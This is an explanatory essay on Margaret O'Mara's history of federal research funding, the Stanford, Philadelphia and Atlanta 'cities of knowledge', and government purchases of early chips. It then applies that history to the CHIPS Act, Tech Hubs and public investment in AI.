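# Margaret O'Mara on federal research funding, industrial policy and public investment in AI

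## How Cold War research money made cities of knowledge

Margaret O'Mara is an American historian of politics and the high-tech economy who holds the Scott and Dorothy Bullitt Chair of American History at the University of Washington. She argues that Cold War public spending laid the foundation of the American technology industry. Her work bears on current disputes about industrial policy (government efforts to build up chosen industries through subsidies, purchases, tax credits or research money) and place-based policy (public spending aimed at the economy of a particular region). Semiconductor subsidies, regional technology hubs and public funding of artificial intelligence research can all be compared with the Cold War spending, so its results and the conditions that produced them are relevant to these disputes.

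O'Mara was an economic and social policy aide in the Clinton White House and the Department of Health and Human Services from 1993 to 1997, according to the University of Washington's *Margaret O'Mara* page. She then took a doctorate in history at the University of Pennsylvania. Her first book on technology, *Cities of Knowledge* (2005), covers 1945 to 1970 and examines why so few of the places that set out to become the next Silicon Valley have succeeded. Her later book, *The Code* (2019), follows Silicon Valley from the military build-up of the 1940s to the recent backlash against technology companies. In that account, as Nextgov's *How Silicon Valley Maintains its Competitive Edge* (2019) describes it, government money reached the Valley through research universities such as Stanford and through federal contracts with firms.

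A city of knowledge, as O'Mara uses the term, is a planned community with a research university at its centre, high-tech firms, and homes for scientists and their families. She calls such places "engines of scientific production". Ordinary postwar suburbs had the homes but not the laboratories. A research park is a managed piece of real estate for research firms. Its link to a university distinguishes it from the more common industrial park, of which the United States had 33 in 1940 and 302 by 1957. A research park can be the showpiece of a city of knowledge, but it provides only the workplace. An industrial cluster is a group of related firms near one another, and it can grow up without a plan or a university. The successful cities of knowledge are suburban, and Wilson (2005), in a review of *Cities of Knowledge* for the journal *Information Research*, suggests that "suburban agglomerations"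 might be a more accurate term than "cities".

### From research grants to real estate

Before the Second World War, private industry developed most new technology, and universities tended to distrust federal money. The war quickly changed this, according to the historian Jason Heppler's published notes, which closely follow the first half of O'Mara's book. The Roosevelt administration set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which paid for hundreds of military projects. In July 1945 the engineer Vannevar Bush published *Science, The Endless Frontier*, which argued for a National Science Foundation run by scientists rather than federal officials. Bush wanted it to support basic research, which seeks knowledge without a product in view, but most of the research Washington funded in the following decades was applied, aimed at particular military or commercial technologies within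 a fairly short time.

Federal spending on research and development more than tripled between 1950 and 1955, to over $3.3 billion. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Congress and President Eisenhower put more money into science and education. Federal funding for basic research rose from $286 million in 1955 to $693 million in 1960 and nearly $1.6 billion in 1965. In 1957 federal funds covered 61 percent of research and development in the electronics industry and 54 percent in communications, and O'Mara writes that military grants alone kept many makers of specialized electronics in business. The government also bought goods and services from these companies, which gave federal officials an interest in where their contractors built.

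Officials funded the research but left others to run it. O'Mara connects this with a peculiarity of American politics, which is that the Cold War required a strong state in a country whose political culture favoured a weak one. Working through universities and private firms met both demands. It also hid the subsidy so well, she argues, that many beneficiaries never recognized it. In an interview with Technical.ly, a technology news site, she said the defence economy put a great deal of money into science and "didn't micromanage what happened."

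Federal research money was spread unevenly, even though the government managed it lightly. One official estimated in 1963 that only 100 of the country's 2,000 institutions of higher education took part in federal research programmes. Of the $1.5 billion that colleges and universities received for science that fiscal year, 28.6 percent went to California and 13.9 percent to the entire Midwest. One reason was that agencies funded places that already had scientists, and the same 25 universities produced two-thirds of the nation's science doctorates in both 1939 and 1965. The other was that Southern Democrats and members of Congress from the Pacific West controlled defence appropriations and steered the money to their own districts. Administrators at ambitious universities responded by lobbying, and some opened permanent offices in Washington.

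The threat of nuclear attack made the location of industry a matter of defence policy. Military planners feared for industry packed into dense cities, and the National Security Act of 1947 created a board whose duties included the "strategic relocation" of industries essential to national security. Dispersal also had support unrelated to nuclear war. Business coalitions already favoured decentralization, and companies moving to the suburbs found tax benefits, less congestion and fewer union members. American campuses had long reflected an older belief that thinking needs quiet and greenery, and General Electric had copied their setting for industry at Nela Park, outside Cleveland, in 1913. A university with suburban land could therefore offer research firms the setting that both they and the federal government wanted. Scientists and engineers, whom employers competed to hire, settled nearby,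 and their presence drew more employers.

O'Mara attributes the rise of cities of knowledge to Cold War spending patterns, economic development policy centred on universities, and local action. The spending was national, though uneven, and her case studies focus mainly on the other two causes.

### Stanford

Frederick Terman, the dean of engineering who had studied under Bush, said that Stanford "emerged from World War II as an underprivileged institution." The Bay Area had been a centre of war work, but most of the projects had gone elsewhere in the region. Terman and his colleagues set out to change both the university and the suburb around it. They had opened a Washington office in 1945, one of the earliest of any university, and they recruited professors from the Ivy League. Stanford's income from federal grants rose from under $2 million in 1951 to $8.3 million in 1960. Most of it came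 from the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, and most of it was for engineering. Terman valued the money partly because it could stimulate industrial innovation beyond the campus.

Few universities could match Stanford's land. The university owned more than 8,000 acres, much of it undeveloped, and its founder had forbidden selling any. So it leased land instead, and industrial tenants readily signed for 51 or 99 years. Wilson dates the first arrivals in the Stanford Industrial Park to 1952. Tenants included General Electric, Hewlett-Packard and Lockheed.

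As landlord, Stanford could impose terms that no city government could have. Buildings had to be low and set back from the road by ninety feet of green, with parking behind them. The university chose the tenants, who needed approval for alterations. These rules were meant to persuade an affluent college town that the industry next door would look nothing like industry. Alf Brandin, who ran the land programme, said in a 1958 talk to developers that the university had been "as tough as we could be" and that companies still wanted to come. The park had 42 firms and about 12,000 workers by 1963, and 60 firms and 18,000 workers by 1969. It earned the university over $13 million net between 1955 and 1968.

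The university also built the homes, and their prices show that it expected affluent residents. Houses in the Stanford Hills subdivision, begun in 1957, cost between $33,000 and $75,000, far beyond the means of blue-collar workers and out of reach for most middle-class families. O'Mara counts the racial homogeneity of the surrounding communities among Stanford's advantages. Professionals who could choose their employer wanted to live among people like themselves, and the Peninsula offered that. Stanford also did not have to clear a neighbourhood to build. Exclusion was therefore part of how the place worked, and a plan that copied only the laboratories would have missed it. Penguin Random House (2020), outlining *The Code*, describes a Valley community that began "remarkably homogeneous and tight-knit" and remained so.

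Stanford still met resistance from the educated residents its development was supposed to attract. Neighbours of Varian Associates, an electronics firm in the park, complained in 1962 of a high-pitched whine at dawn and of acid fumes that damaged trees and cars. A resident near Lockheed wrote to the *Palo Alto Times* about the federal agent who came once a month to test the leaves for radioactivity. When the university proposed in 1960 to extend the park toward the foothills, its president, Wallace Sterling, received about 400 letters against and 50 in favour. Stanford easily won the referendum that November, but it scaled back its plans and stopped assuming that it could settle such matters in private. It also dropped the word "Industrial" from the park's name. Heppler's notes date that change to the aftermath of the vote, when a university memorandum described the old name as "a real red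 flag", whereas the review essay *Looking for the City of Knowledge* (Tropics of Meta, 2011) dates it to the 1970s.

### Philadelphia

The University of Pennsylvania (Penn) was in a built-up neighbourhood of an industrial city that was losing its factories, and its campus was in poor repair. *Penn's Great Expansion* (Puckett, 2013) quotes Martin Meyerson, later the university's president, who remembered streets "choked with traffic" and decaying buildings when he arrived in 1952. Penn had adopted a master plan in 1948, and it was able to carry the plan out through federal urban renewal, which let cities clear districts for redevelopment.

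The University City Science Center, an urban research park incorporated in 1963, was the means of attracting science. It was the major project of the West Philadelphia Corporation, a coalition of local universities and medical institutions in which Penn was the majority shareholder. The city's Redevelopment Authority assigned it land in an area labelled Unit 3, where people already lived in a largely poor and mostly Black neighbourhood known as the Black Bottom. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *University City Science Center* article reports that 2,653 people were displaced from Unit 3, roughly 78 percent of them Black, and attributes just over half of the displacements to the centre and a high school planned alongside it. AIA Philadelphia's *Once The Black Bottom* attributes 1,472 displacements to those two projects.

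Residents and student allies protested, but the Redevelopment Authority did not listen. Students and activists who occupied Penn's College Hall in the winter of 1969 won a pledge from the Science Center to give back land west of 39th Street for low-income housing, which opened in 1982–83. According to Puckett, resentment of Penn over the removals has lasted nearly sixty years.

The centre attracted less research than hoped. According to Penn's West Philadelphia Collaborative History, for its first half-century it operated far more as a real estate developer than as a recruiter of research and development, and many of its tenants had nothing to do with science.

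O'Mara attributes this partly to forces that nobody at Penn controlled and partly to the city's strategy. Her book stresses the decline of manufacturing and the movement of jobs and people to newer suburbs and the Sunbelt, the fast-growing states of the South and West. In the Technical.ly interview, she added that federal funding had not flowed to Philadelphia as it had to some other places. She also faults the city's leaders for directing their strategy "entirely at the white professionals and firms" already on their way to the suburbs. They wanted high technology to halt racial and economic change in West Philadelphia, and in her view technology generally fails when it is used as a tool for some other urban problem. Penn did try to sell University City as a lively urban district, an approach she considers ahead of its time. The clearances also affected university policy well beyond Philadelphia.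 *Beyond town and gown* (O'Mara, 2012) argues that the urban crisis of the 1960s strongly influenced how large American research universities develop land and address social problems in their cities.

### Atlanta

Atlanta did well in media and business services but never became known as a centre of high technology, even though it looks at first like a better candidate. It was a growing Sunbelt city that benefited from Pentagon spending, and it had the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), an engineering school whose alumni held many influential positions in the city.

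Local politicians seem to have been the first to push for a science city, hoping to build on Georgia Tech's modest strengths. The institute ranked much lower in science than Stanford, and because it was part of a state system of public higher education, its administrators could not act alone as Terman and Sterling had. According to Wilson, O'Mara's conclusion is political: city politicians, state politicians and the institute's own leaders wanted different things. When Georgia Tech tried to expand its campus, it met opposition from residents of working-class neighbourhoods, white as well as Black.

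Race shaped the geography in another way. The fullest summary of the Atlanta chapter, in Tropics of Meta, describes city leaders who preferred a sprawling metropolis of segregated suburbs that people reached by car. This layout served white professionals much as Palo Alto did, but it scattered research firms and offices across the region. Georgia Tech had neither the money nor the leverage to create a district where they could gather around it.

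### What three cases can carry

Scholars received the book well. BookCurl, a bookseller, reprints praise from two academic reviews on its *Cities of Knowledge* page. Daniel Lee Kleinman, in the *Journal of American History*, wrote that O'Mara's emphasis on place added "an important new dimension" to debate about the Cold War economy. Jane Marceau valued the book for showing that even other American cities found Stanford's success very hard to repeat. Booksellers select favorable quotes, but both reviewers agree with the longer reviews that O'Mara's contribution was to move the story of Silicon Valley away from inventors and toward land, universities and appropriations.

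The comparison best supports a negative finding, that national policy alone was not enough to create a city of knowledge, since all three universities had the same national policy and only one of them got such a city. Atlanta is the strongest evidence, because defence money reached the region and high technology did not take hold. If little federal money reached Philadelphia, its failure may show only that the money was necessary, and it is weaker evidence on whether local mistakes would have wasted a larger sum. A shortage of trained people is an unlikely explanation, at least for the state as a whole, since Pennsylvania was one of six states that together had half of the nation's scientists.

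It is harder to say which local condition mattered most. Stanford differed from the other two in nearly every way: it was suburban, rich in land, strong in physics and engineering, close to defence installations, and surrounded by prosperous white communities. Three cases are too few to separate the effects of so many differences. More cases would help, and the reviewers' main complaint is about those O'Mara left out. Heppler points out that she does not examine Harvard or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He also asks how a public university in a suburb would have fared, and whether high-tech firms could create such a place without a major research university.

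Boston doesn't fit O'Mara's argument about geography well, because it is an old northeastern city that became a capital of software and biotechnology. It fits her argument about institutions better, since Harvard and MIT were at the centre of the small group that Washington funded from the start. Her omission of North Carolina's Research Triangle Park is more serious. Tropics of Meta observes that the region's political culture presumably resembled Atlanta's, yet its park became almost as renowned as Stanford. Southern politics alone therefore cannot explain what went wrong in Atlanta, though quarrels particular to Georgia might.

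Researchers also dispute whether the parks had any effect. The sociologist Stephen Appold, whose work the same essay cites, compared places across the United States and found that those with research parks were not much better at attracting and keeping scientific industry than those without. Places with a significant university did tend to have more research activity over time. The essay concludes that Stanford made its park great, and not the reverse. This is consistent with O'Mara's emphasis on the university, but it makes the landscaping and leases, which later imitators found easiest to copy, seem less important. The correlation with universities is also ambiguous, since federal agencies favoured universities that were already strong.

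O'Mara ends the book with four lessons, which Wilson lists: a city of knowledge needs a lot of money, a powerful university, control over land in the right location, and leaders who treat high-tech development as the end and not the means. The list is a convincing description of Stanford, but Huntsville, Alabama, is an exception to it as a set of requirements. Huntsville became a centre of rocketry after Wernher von Braun arrived around the time of the Korean War. Tropics of Meta attributes the city's rise almost wholly to defence spending, which suggests that enough federal money in one place could make up for the lack of a university like Stanford.

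## The argument that government has always shaped frontier technology

In *The Code*, O'Mara turns from three universities to the technology industry as a whole. She argues that federal money reached Northern California early and in very large amounts, and that it worked indirectly, through universities, defence contractors and competing start-ups. In her account, founders and investors then built companies on the research, orders and trained people that this money provided. If she is right, the popular story that entrepreneurs built the industry without government is false.

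People in the technology industry have said that it did not seek government help. The historian Patrick McCray (2019), in *Silicon Valley*, a review of *The Code*, quotes Ed Zschau, who won a California seat in Congress in 1982 and said that the industries he spoke for had "never asked for government help." In 1996 Steve Jobs told the Clinton White House that Silicon Valley "doesn't traditionally look for handouts," though he had lobbied Congress for a tax break in the early 1980s.

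In the Scholars Strategy Network's *The Past and Future of Big Tech* (2024), an interview recorded in 2021, O'Mara said that big government does not deserve all the credit. In her account, federal money flowed into the region "in a way that is allowing private enterprise to flourish."

### Large sums, spent at arm's length

The easiest premise to accept is that the government spent heavily. In a 2023 Hoover Institution interview, O'Mara described Silicon Valley's first twenty years as "chiefly almost entirely a defense economy." Lockheed remained the region's largest employer until the 1980s, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

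O'Mara puts more weight on how the government spent the money. She told Good Authority, a political science site, that this was what mattered, because the funding was decentralized and competitive. Anti-communism strengthened Americans' usual distrust of a strong state. Officials knew that the public would see state-led projects as "Communist", according to *A History Lesson That Shatters the Mythology of Silicon Valley* (2022), the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's summary of a conversation with O'Mara.

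Federal spending on missiles and satellites helped create Silicon Valley, but nobody in Washington planned that result. O'Mara often points out that President Eisenhower never declared he would build a science city in Northern California, and in Bunk's *The Hidden History of How the Government Kick-Started Silicon Valley* she calls government a catalyst "in ways that are perhaps not consciously intended." The spending had the effect of an industrial policy but was not intended as one, so it is an imperfect precedent for programmes that set out to create an industry.

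The Soviet Union is a test case for the second premise. Niall Ferguson, who interviewed O'Mara at Hoover, observed that the Soviets had scientists, universities and a large defence budget but still failed to reproduce the American semiconductor industry. This fits O'Mara's view that the form of spending mattered, but it fits equally well with the view that private competition was the main cause of American success. The United States had both competing firms and a government that paid them, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

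The Nation's *How Silicon Valley Broke the Economy*, a critical review of *The Code*, warns liberals against reading the book as a big-government success story. American leaders sent public money to private industry because they trusted the market to produce technology, and in the reviewer's account that trust later spread to schools, health care and many other areas.

### The first customer for the integrated circuit

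Early integrated circuits are the best evidence for O'Mara's argument, because there are yearly figures for who bought them. An integrated circuit, or chip, combines transistors and their connections in a single piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby made one by hand at Texas Instruments in September 1958. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor conceived of a similar circuit and a practical way to manufacture it, and Fairchild filed for a patent in July 1959. The two private companies had invented the chip before the government placed any large order for it.

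The first chips were expensive, so engineers used them sparingly, where small size and low power consumption mattered most. The Computer History Museum's *ICs Rocket to Success* identifies aerospace as one such field. O'Mara's favourite example is Fairchild, which eight engineers founded in the autumn of 1957, just as Sputnik went into orbit. She says government contracts made up the vast majority of its business for its first few years, although histories of Silicon Valley treat it as the model of the independent start-up.

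FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) quotes a study by Slomovic that credits two purchasing decisions with moving chips into large-scale production. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for the Apollo spacecraft would use Fairchild's circuits. The Air Force soon chose integrated circuits for the guidance system of its Minuteman II missile. Both agencies were taking a considerable risk on a new technology. History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* reproduces the economist Richard Nelson's figures for what followed. Subtracting federal purchases from his totals gives the last column:

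| Year | Federal share of shipments | Federal purchases ($ millions) | Other purchases ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 1 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 6 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 22 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 70 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 130 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 197 |

Federal purchases rose every year, but the government's share fell because purchases by other customers grew faster, from about $1 million worth of chips in 1963 to $197 million worth in 1968. O'Mara argues that large government orders let manufacturers scale up, which lowered costs and made chips cheap enough for commercial products. The timing supports her. Engineers were still arguing in 1963 over whether integrated circuits had a future. The start-up Scientific Data Systems shipped the first computer to use them in 1964, and IBM followed only in 1969.

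Besides supplying revenue, military procurement may have encouraged private research and helped spread technology between firms. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, written while he ran Fairchild's semiconductor division, Noyce estimated that an initial $2 million of government money had led to about $100 million of research and development, much of it paid for by companies. But he was praising a customer, and some of those companies might have done the research anyway. The Pentagon also used "second source" contracts, which required at least two firms to produce any chip it bought, so no single supplier could keep the whole benefit of a federal order. Employ America, a research group, argues that these contracts tied purchasing to the transfer of technology between firms.

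NASA was probably buying less than 60 percent of American integrated circuits by the mid-1960s, although that figure is often repeated. FedTech reports it, drawing on a PBS documentary. According to the Computer History Museum's *Aerospace systems are the first applications for ICs in computers*, the Apollo computer used 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each. That is $4 million to $6 million, while total shipments from 1962 through 1965 came to $140 million. NASA had other projects, but the museum also reports that Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single consumer by 1965, when the entire federal government bought 72 percent. The 60 percent figure may belong to an earlier year, when the market was tiny.

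Texas Instruments, a Dallas company, won the contract to design 22 custom circuits for the Minuteman missile, and Westinghouse developed others. These purchases are strong evidence that Washington created the first market for chips, but weaker evidence that federal orders explain why so much of the industry settled in Silicon Valley.

### Research, schools, investors and rules

O'Mara also points to several other things governments did, though the evidence for them varies. The most familiar is funding research. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sponsored the creation of the internet, and she told Good Authority that it remains the major source of funding for leading computer science programmes. According to The New Republic, Google started while its two founders were Stanford graduate students working on a federally funded digital library project. O'Mara thinks such grants mattered in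 computing mainly because they trained people. In the unSILOed Podcast episode *Beyond The Myth of Silicon Valley’s Origins*, she calls Stanford "a people factory" and contrasts computing with biotechnology, where companies more often grow directly out of laboratory discoveries.

Research support, like the government's role in the chip figures, mattered most before there was much of an industry. Langlois and Mowery (1995), in *The Federal Government Role in the Development of the American Software Industry*, found that defence-related support was crucial at the start of the software industry, but that the flow of benefits soon began to reverse as military needs diverged from those of a growing commercial market.

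O'Mara considers education the most overlooked ingredient. She told Marketplace in *We love stories about Silicon Valley success, but what is its history?* (2019) that the engineers who came west in the 1950s were mostly middle-class young men without connections, and that Steve Jobs's public high school had a computer lab in the late 1960s. McCray adds that the National Defense Education Act, passed after Sputnik, put tens of millions of dollars into classrooms and curricula, and that tuition at the University of California was practically free in the 1960s. Much of this money was state and local, so these examples support a claim about government in general better than one about the federal government.

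The government supported venture capital, or investment in young and risky companies in return for part ownership, through a 1958 law. It created Small Business Investment Companies, private funds that could add federal money to the money they raised. McCray, who dates the law to 1960, reports that the government put in three dollars for every private dollar and also offered generous tax breaks. A fund that raised $1 million could thus invest $4 million. If the federal share was a loan, a 50 percent gain on the portfolio would triple the private investors' stake before interest, and a 25 percent loss would wipe it out. The programme made venture investing much more attractive to people willing to take that risk.

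Venture capital existed before the 1958 law. O'Mara told Nextgov that the Harvard professor Georges Doriot and a group of Boston bankers were already backing young scientific companies in the 1940s. Fairchild found its outside financing in 1957. Federal money enlarged venture capital in the Valley at an important moment.

Government also shaped technology through legislation. The immigration law of 1965 ended national quotas dating from the 1920s, and many of the people it admitted later founded companies. *The Valley and the “Swamp”* (Hackford, 2019), an account of a public conversation between O'Mara and former White House official Tom Kalil, adds the tax and investment laws of the 1970s, which made more capital available to start-ups. The Bayh-Dole Act let universities patent federally funded discoveries.

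O'Mara argues that government also shapes technology "when it consciously chooses not to" regulate, as with the internet in the 1990s. This is reasonable for a deliberate decision such as the 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. But if any inaction counted as evidence of government influence, just as action does, her argument would be impossible to refute.

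Kalil said at the same event that, even with public support, firms still had to turn inventions into effective products and invest their own resources in doing so. This is compatible with O'Mara's account. She argues against the belief that entrepreneurs succeeded without public help, and the chip orders alone are enough to refute it.

### Why the Valley and not Los Angeles or Boston

The Valley's location is much harder to explain. O'Mara partly accepts the old explanation that distance from Washington left engineers free to experiment. She calls the early Valley an "entrepreneurial Galapagos", a place so far from the centres of government and finance that it developed its own kinds of business. Law firms, investors, marketing agencies and even property developers came to specialize in young founders who had technical skill but little idea how to run a company. The isolation also kept many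 able outsiders from getting a hearing, because investors backed people they knew or people who resembled earlier successes.

McCray thinks the analogy is flawed because the Valley depended on Washington's money and on older banks, and had close ties to Boston, Los Angeles and Seattle. Even Shockley Semiconductor, the laboratory Fairchild's founders left, belonged to Beckman Instruments of Pasadena. He is right that the Valley was never economically isolated, but a narrower version of O'Mara's point still holds, which is that the money came from far away while the habits of doing business developed locally. Distance cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Los Angeles and Seattle were just as far from Washington and became centres of aerospace instead.

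Those two cities also received a lot of defence money, so the money cannot be the whole explanation either. O'Mara replies that the Valley already specialized in what the military was about to need. Local companies such as Hewlett-Packard worked on radio and small electronics before the war, and missiles and spacecraft required electronics that were light, small and powerful. Chips, unlike guided missiles, also had a commercial future, so a chip maker could use military orders to reach civilian customers. O'Mara stresses that the Valley's firms became more than defence contractors.

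AnnaLee Saxenian gives more credit to local business culture. Her book *Regional Advantage* (1994) compares the Valley with Route 128, the high-tech corridor outside Boston, and argues that the Valley adapted better because its engineers changed jobs often and shared knowledge across firms, while Boston's companies were more self-contained. When Nextgov's interviewer described Saxenian's theory as being about a region able to leap from one technology to the next, O'Mara answered that the leaps were smaller than they looked. The microchip led to the microprocessor, which made the personal computer possible, and the region benefited again from the internet because it had always built small electronics and communications devices.

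This answer explains the Valley's continuity better than Boston's decline. Boston had MIT, Harvard, plenty of federal research money and easier access to investors, and in the mid-1950s it looked far more likely than the Valley to become the technology capital. Since both regions had federal support, business culture is a plausible reason their fortunes differed. Saxenian's and O'Mara's explanations can both be correct, because federal spending helps explain why the country had an advanced electronics industry, and local culture helps explain where it grew fastest.

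### How strong a claim the history supports

There is very strong evidence that government shaped the industry, meaning that without government involvement it would have looked different or developed at another time or place. It is less certain that government was necessary. Private companies invented the integrated circuit, and commercial customers were buying most of the output within a decade, so a commercial market would probably have developed eventually. It would almost certainly have developed more slowly, since federal agencies bought nearly every chip in the first two years and most of them for the next three.

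If "caused" means that federal money was enough on its own, the claim is false. Atlanta, Los Angeles and the Soviet Union all had defence money without becoming another Silicon Valley. The Carnegie Endowment lists government support as one of six components of the Valley's economy, alongside venture capital, skilled people, university ties, a mix of large and small firms, and professional services, and says each requires all the others. McCray calls the causes "profoundly entangled". *The Code* is most persuasive as a correction to histories that leave government out, but it gives little basis for ranking government above the other causes.

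The word "always" also needs care, because O'Mara was describing Silicon Valley when she told Good Authority that the government "has been present all along", and most of her evidence begins in the 1940s. The pattern can be traced further back in that region. Leland Stanford founded his university with a fortune from a railway that depended on federal support. In the 1910s and 1920s, the Navy and the Army's Signal Corps were the most reliable customers for the area's radio equipment, partly because the United States had acquired territory across the Pacific and ships needed to communicate with the shore. Even then, McCray writes, the push for formal research came from amateur enthusiasts and the commercial radio industry.

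The record supports the claim that public money and public rules have affected Silicon Valley in every period since the 1940s, with government purchases mattering most at the beginning. But a century of government involvement in one part of California does not establish a rule for all frontier technology, which before the Second World War came mostly from private industry. Federal involvement also had gaps within the Valley. When chip makers began moving work to East Asia in 1963, "no one was really paying attention" in Washington, O'Mara said at Hoover. The governments that influenced that decision were in places such as Singapore, which courted American firms.

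### The cost of depending on the military

O'Mara sees a drawback in relying on military money. She said at Hoover that war is the one thing the United States "has been willing to spend copiously on", and the Soviet threat gave politicians room to fund research with no immediate use. But this reliance left Silicon Valley vulnerable when military spending fell in the 1960s. The military was also the Valley's best customer, so its purposes influenced what engineers there built.

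Sharon Weinberger, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues in The Salt Lake Tribune's *Silicon Valley was never pacifist; it just followed the customers* (2026) that technology companies turned away from defence when consumer markets, including China's, offered more money. She argues that they came back when China closed its market and the Pentagon became a leading buyer of AI. Nine AI companies or their major investors had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for Defense Department work in a single fiscal year, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

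O'Mara is concerned about how quickly the companies have moved. In San Jose Inside's *The Militarization of Silicon Valley*, a 2025 *New York Times* report, she called them "hyper competitive" and said that in their drive to enter defence "there isn't a lot of pausing to think." Engineers at Google and Meta told the same reporter that companies would have little control over how the military used their weapons. The Nation's reviewer goes further and doubts that a technology industry with roots in Cold War militarism can serve human welfare at all. O'Mara is more hopeful, and ends *The Code* by suggesting that a more diverse generation of technologists might correct the industry's faults.

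## Chip subsidies, regional hubs and the search for another Silicon Valley

Foreign leaders have gone to Silicon Valley for ideas since at least 1960, when Charles de Gaulle toured the research parks and shopping centres of Palo Alto. For years O'Mara told would-be imitators that copying the Valley was harder than they thought. Her *Essays, articles, & op-eds* includes "We are Not the 'Next Silicon Valley'" (2008) and "Don't Try this at Home" (2010). iLook China's *Silicone "Juice" in China* (2010), a blog post that disputes her argument, quotes her as writing that countries with long histories of central control were "still convinced they can order up success."

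She revised this view in a January 2020 essay, *Everyone Wanted To Be Silicon Valley*. O'Mara wrote that research parks and generous tax breaks had attracted branch offices of multinational companies but had seldom produced a lively community of start-ups. But by 2020 she saw start-up clusters in many parts of the world. Technology companies had become freer to choose where they worked, and governments had turned from building research parks to attracting and keeping skilled people. Her example was Lisbon, where the government used incentives to discourage Portuguese engineers and businesspeople from leaving for technology regions abroad.

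O'Mara drew the essay's main lesson from Amazon's search for a second headquarters, HQ2. Parilla reports in *America's Cities Compete for Amazon* that the company received 238 proposals from North American cities in October 2017. Amazon said the site could eventually employ 50,000 people at an average of $100,000 a year. It asked bidders about their workforce, transit, universities and tax incentives, and chose New York City and Northern Virginia, where it was already expanding. After a political backlash it gave up the New York plan, but it kept growing in the city without the tax breaks, as did Google, Apple and Facebook. O'Mara concluded that technology companies choose locations for "talent, not tax breaks or fancy facilities." Charleston and Randall had suggested much the same in *What Lessons Can We Learn from Amazon's HQ2 Drama?* when Amazon announced its choice, and warned that the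 subsidies might be a windfall for the company.

New York is good evidence against tax breaks, because Amazon grew there without them. The HQ2 contest is weaker evidence for O'Mara's other claim, that clusters have spread. If companies follow talent and talent gathers in a few large cities, most of the 238 bidders had little chance whatever they offered. Her evidence for the spread of clusters came mainly from her travels and interviews in autumn 2019.

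O'Mara did not conclude that a place could now reproduce Silicon Valley. In January 2023 she told the Hoover Institution that imitation is "the easiest type of economic development" and that Silicon Valley was the product of a particular history. Her two positions are compatible, since a region can build a technology economy without following the Valley's path. She also cared about how such growth affected cities, and urged Amazon to help reduce inequality, protect affordable housing and support cities in raising tax revenue, in a passage reprinted by the History News Network's *Margaret O'Mara has a word of advice to Amazon*.

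### The CHIPS and Science Act

The federal government took up the same problem on August 9, 2022, when President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act. The law authorized roughly $280 billion but appropriated only $52.7 billion, according to The Washington Times' *CHIPS Act*. An authorization lets Congress fund a programme up to a stated sum, but the programme gets no money until Congress appropriates it.

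Most of the appropriated money was for semiconductors, including $39 billion to subsidize manufacturing in the United States and about $13 billion for research and workforce training. Companies could also claim a tax credit worth 25 percent of their investment in chip plants, a rate Congress later raised to 35 percent. Another $174 billion was for public research in science and technology, but nearly all of it was authorized but not appropriated.

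The Act also created the Regional Technology and Innovation Hubs programme, or Tech Hubs. A hub is a consortium of companies, local colleges and universities, industry groups and development organizations that tries to make its region a world leader in a chosen technology within ten years. Within days of the signing, Melissa Roberts Chapman of the Federation of American Scientists pointed out in *CHIPS and Science Highlights* (2022) that the law gave the hubs an authorization "if not funding".

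The table uses figures from the *Regional Technology and Innovation Hubs (Tech Hubs)* page of the Economic Development Administration, the Department of Commerce agency that runs the programme. The first two averages show what each hub would have received if all 31 had shared the money equally.

| Stage | Amount | Hubs | Average per hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization, over five years | $10 billion | 31 | $323 million |
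| Appropriations to July 2026 | over $800 million | 31 | about $26 million |
| First awards, July 2024 | $504 million | 12 | $42 million |
| Second awards, July 2026 | $169 million | 6 | $28 million |

Congress has therefore supplied about 8 percent of what it authorized. The agency named the 31 hubs in October 2023, and the 19 that missed the first large awards got $500,000 each. I-Connect007's *Biden-Harris Administration Awards Additional $210 Million Tech Hub Grants* reported that the Biden administration later announced $210 million for six more. The Commerce Department rescinded that round in May 2025, according to Mary Scott Nabers' *EDA accelerates U.S. tech competitiveness under $220M NOFO* (2025), a newsletter for government contractors. The department then held a new competition among the same 19 hubs.

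The Economic Development Administration's *U.S. Department of Commerce Intends to Invest $169 Million in Tech Hubs* (2026) lists the winners. The largest sum, $38 million, is for processing critical minerals in Missouri. The others are for biological manufacturing around Kansas City, nuclear energy in Idaho and Wyoming, quantum components in the Midwest, forest products in Maine and drug manufacturing in Virginia. Thirteen of the 31 hubs still have no large award.

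In the Hoover interview, O'Mara said she was "impressed by the amount of money" in the Act and expected it to have some effect. She said it was meant to spread high-tech manufacturing to new and economically depressed places, but that this "doesn't necessarily mean those places are going to be revived." She thought it might work best alongside small technology clusters that were already growing. These comments were about the Act's regional aim in general, and she did not mention Tech Hubs. She also thought it was correct to frame the Act as an answer to a national security threat, and that the Act had won broader support than a purely domestic economic programme would have.

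### The chip subsidies by late 2026

The manufacturing programme survived the change of president in 2025, though on different terms. The fullest account is *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. It reports that the Commerce Department had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies for 49 projects by July 2026, and had paid out $13.1 billion by April of that year.

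The gap between awards and payments is mostly deliberate. Commerce normally pays a company only after it reaches a milestone, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or producing a minimum number of chips. If the company misses the project's final deadline, the government may demand its money back. Companies had completed 24 milestones by April, all by their contractual due dates. Of the 125 still in progress, nine were behind their expected schedule, though none had passed its due date.

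The research programme has fared much worse. Commerce cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress had appropriated for chip research, including the award for a National Semiconductor Technology Center, which the law requires. It had spent about 5 percent of the $11 billion. GAO found no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements, and Commerce agreed to produce one. In July 2026 the Department of Commerce (2026) announced letters of intent to give seven companies $874 million for research on chips and related technology, much of it for AI. The department will take a minority stake in each company.

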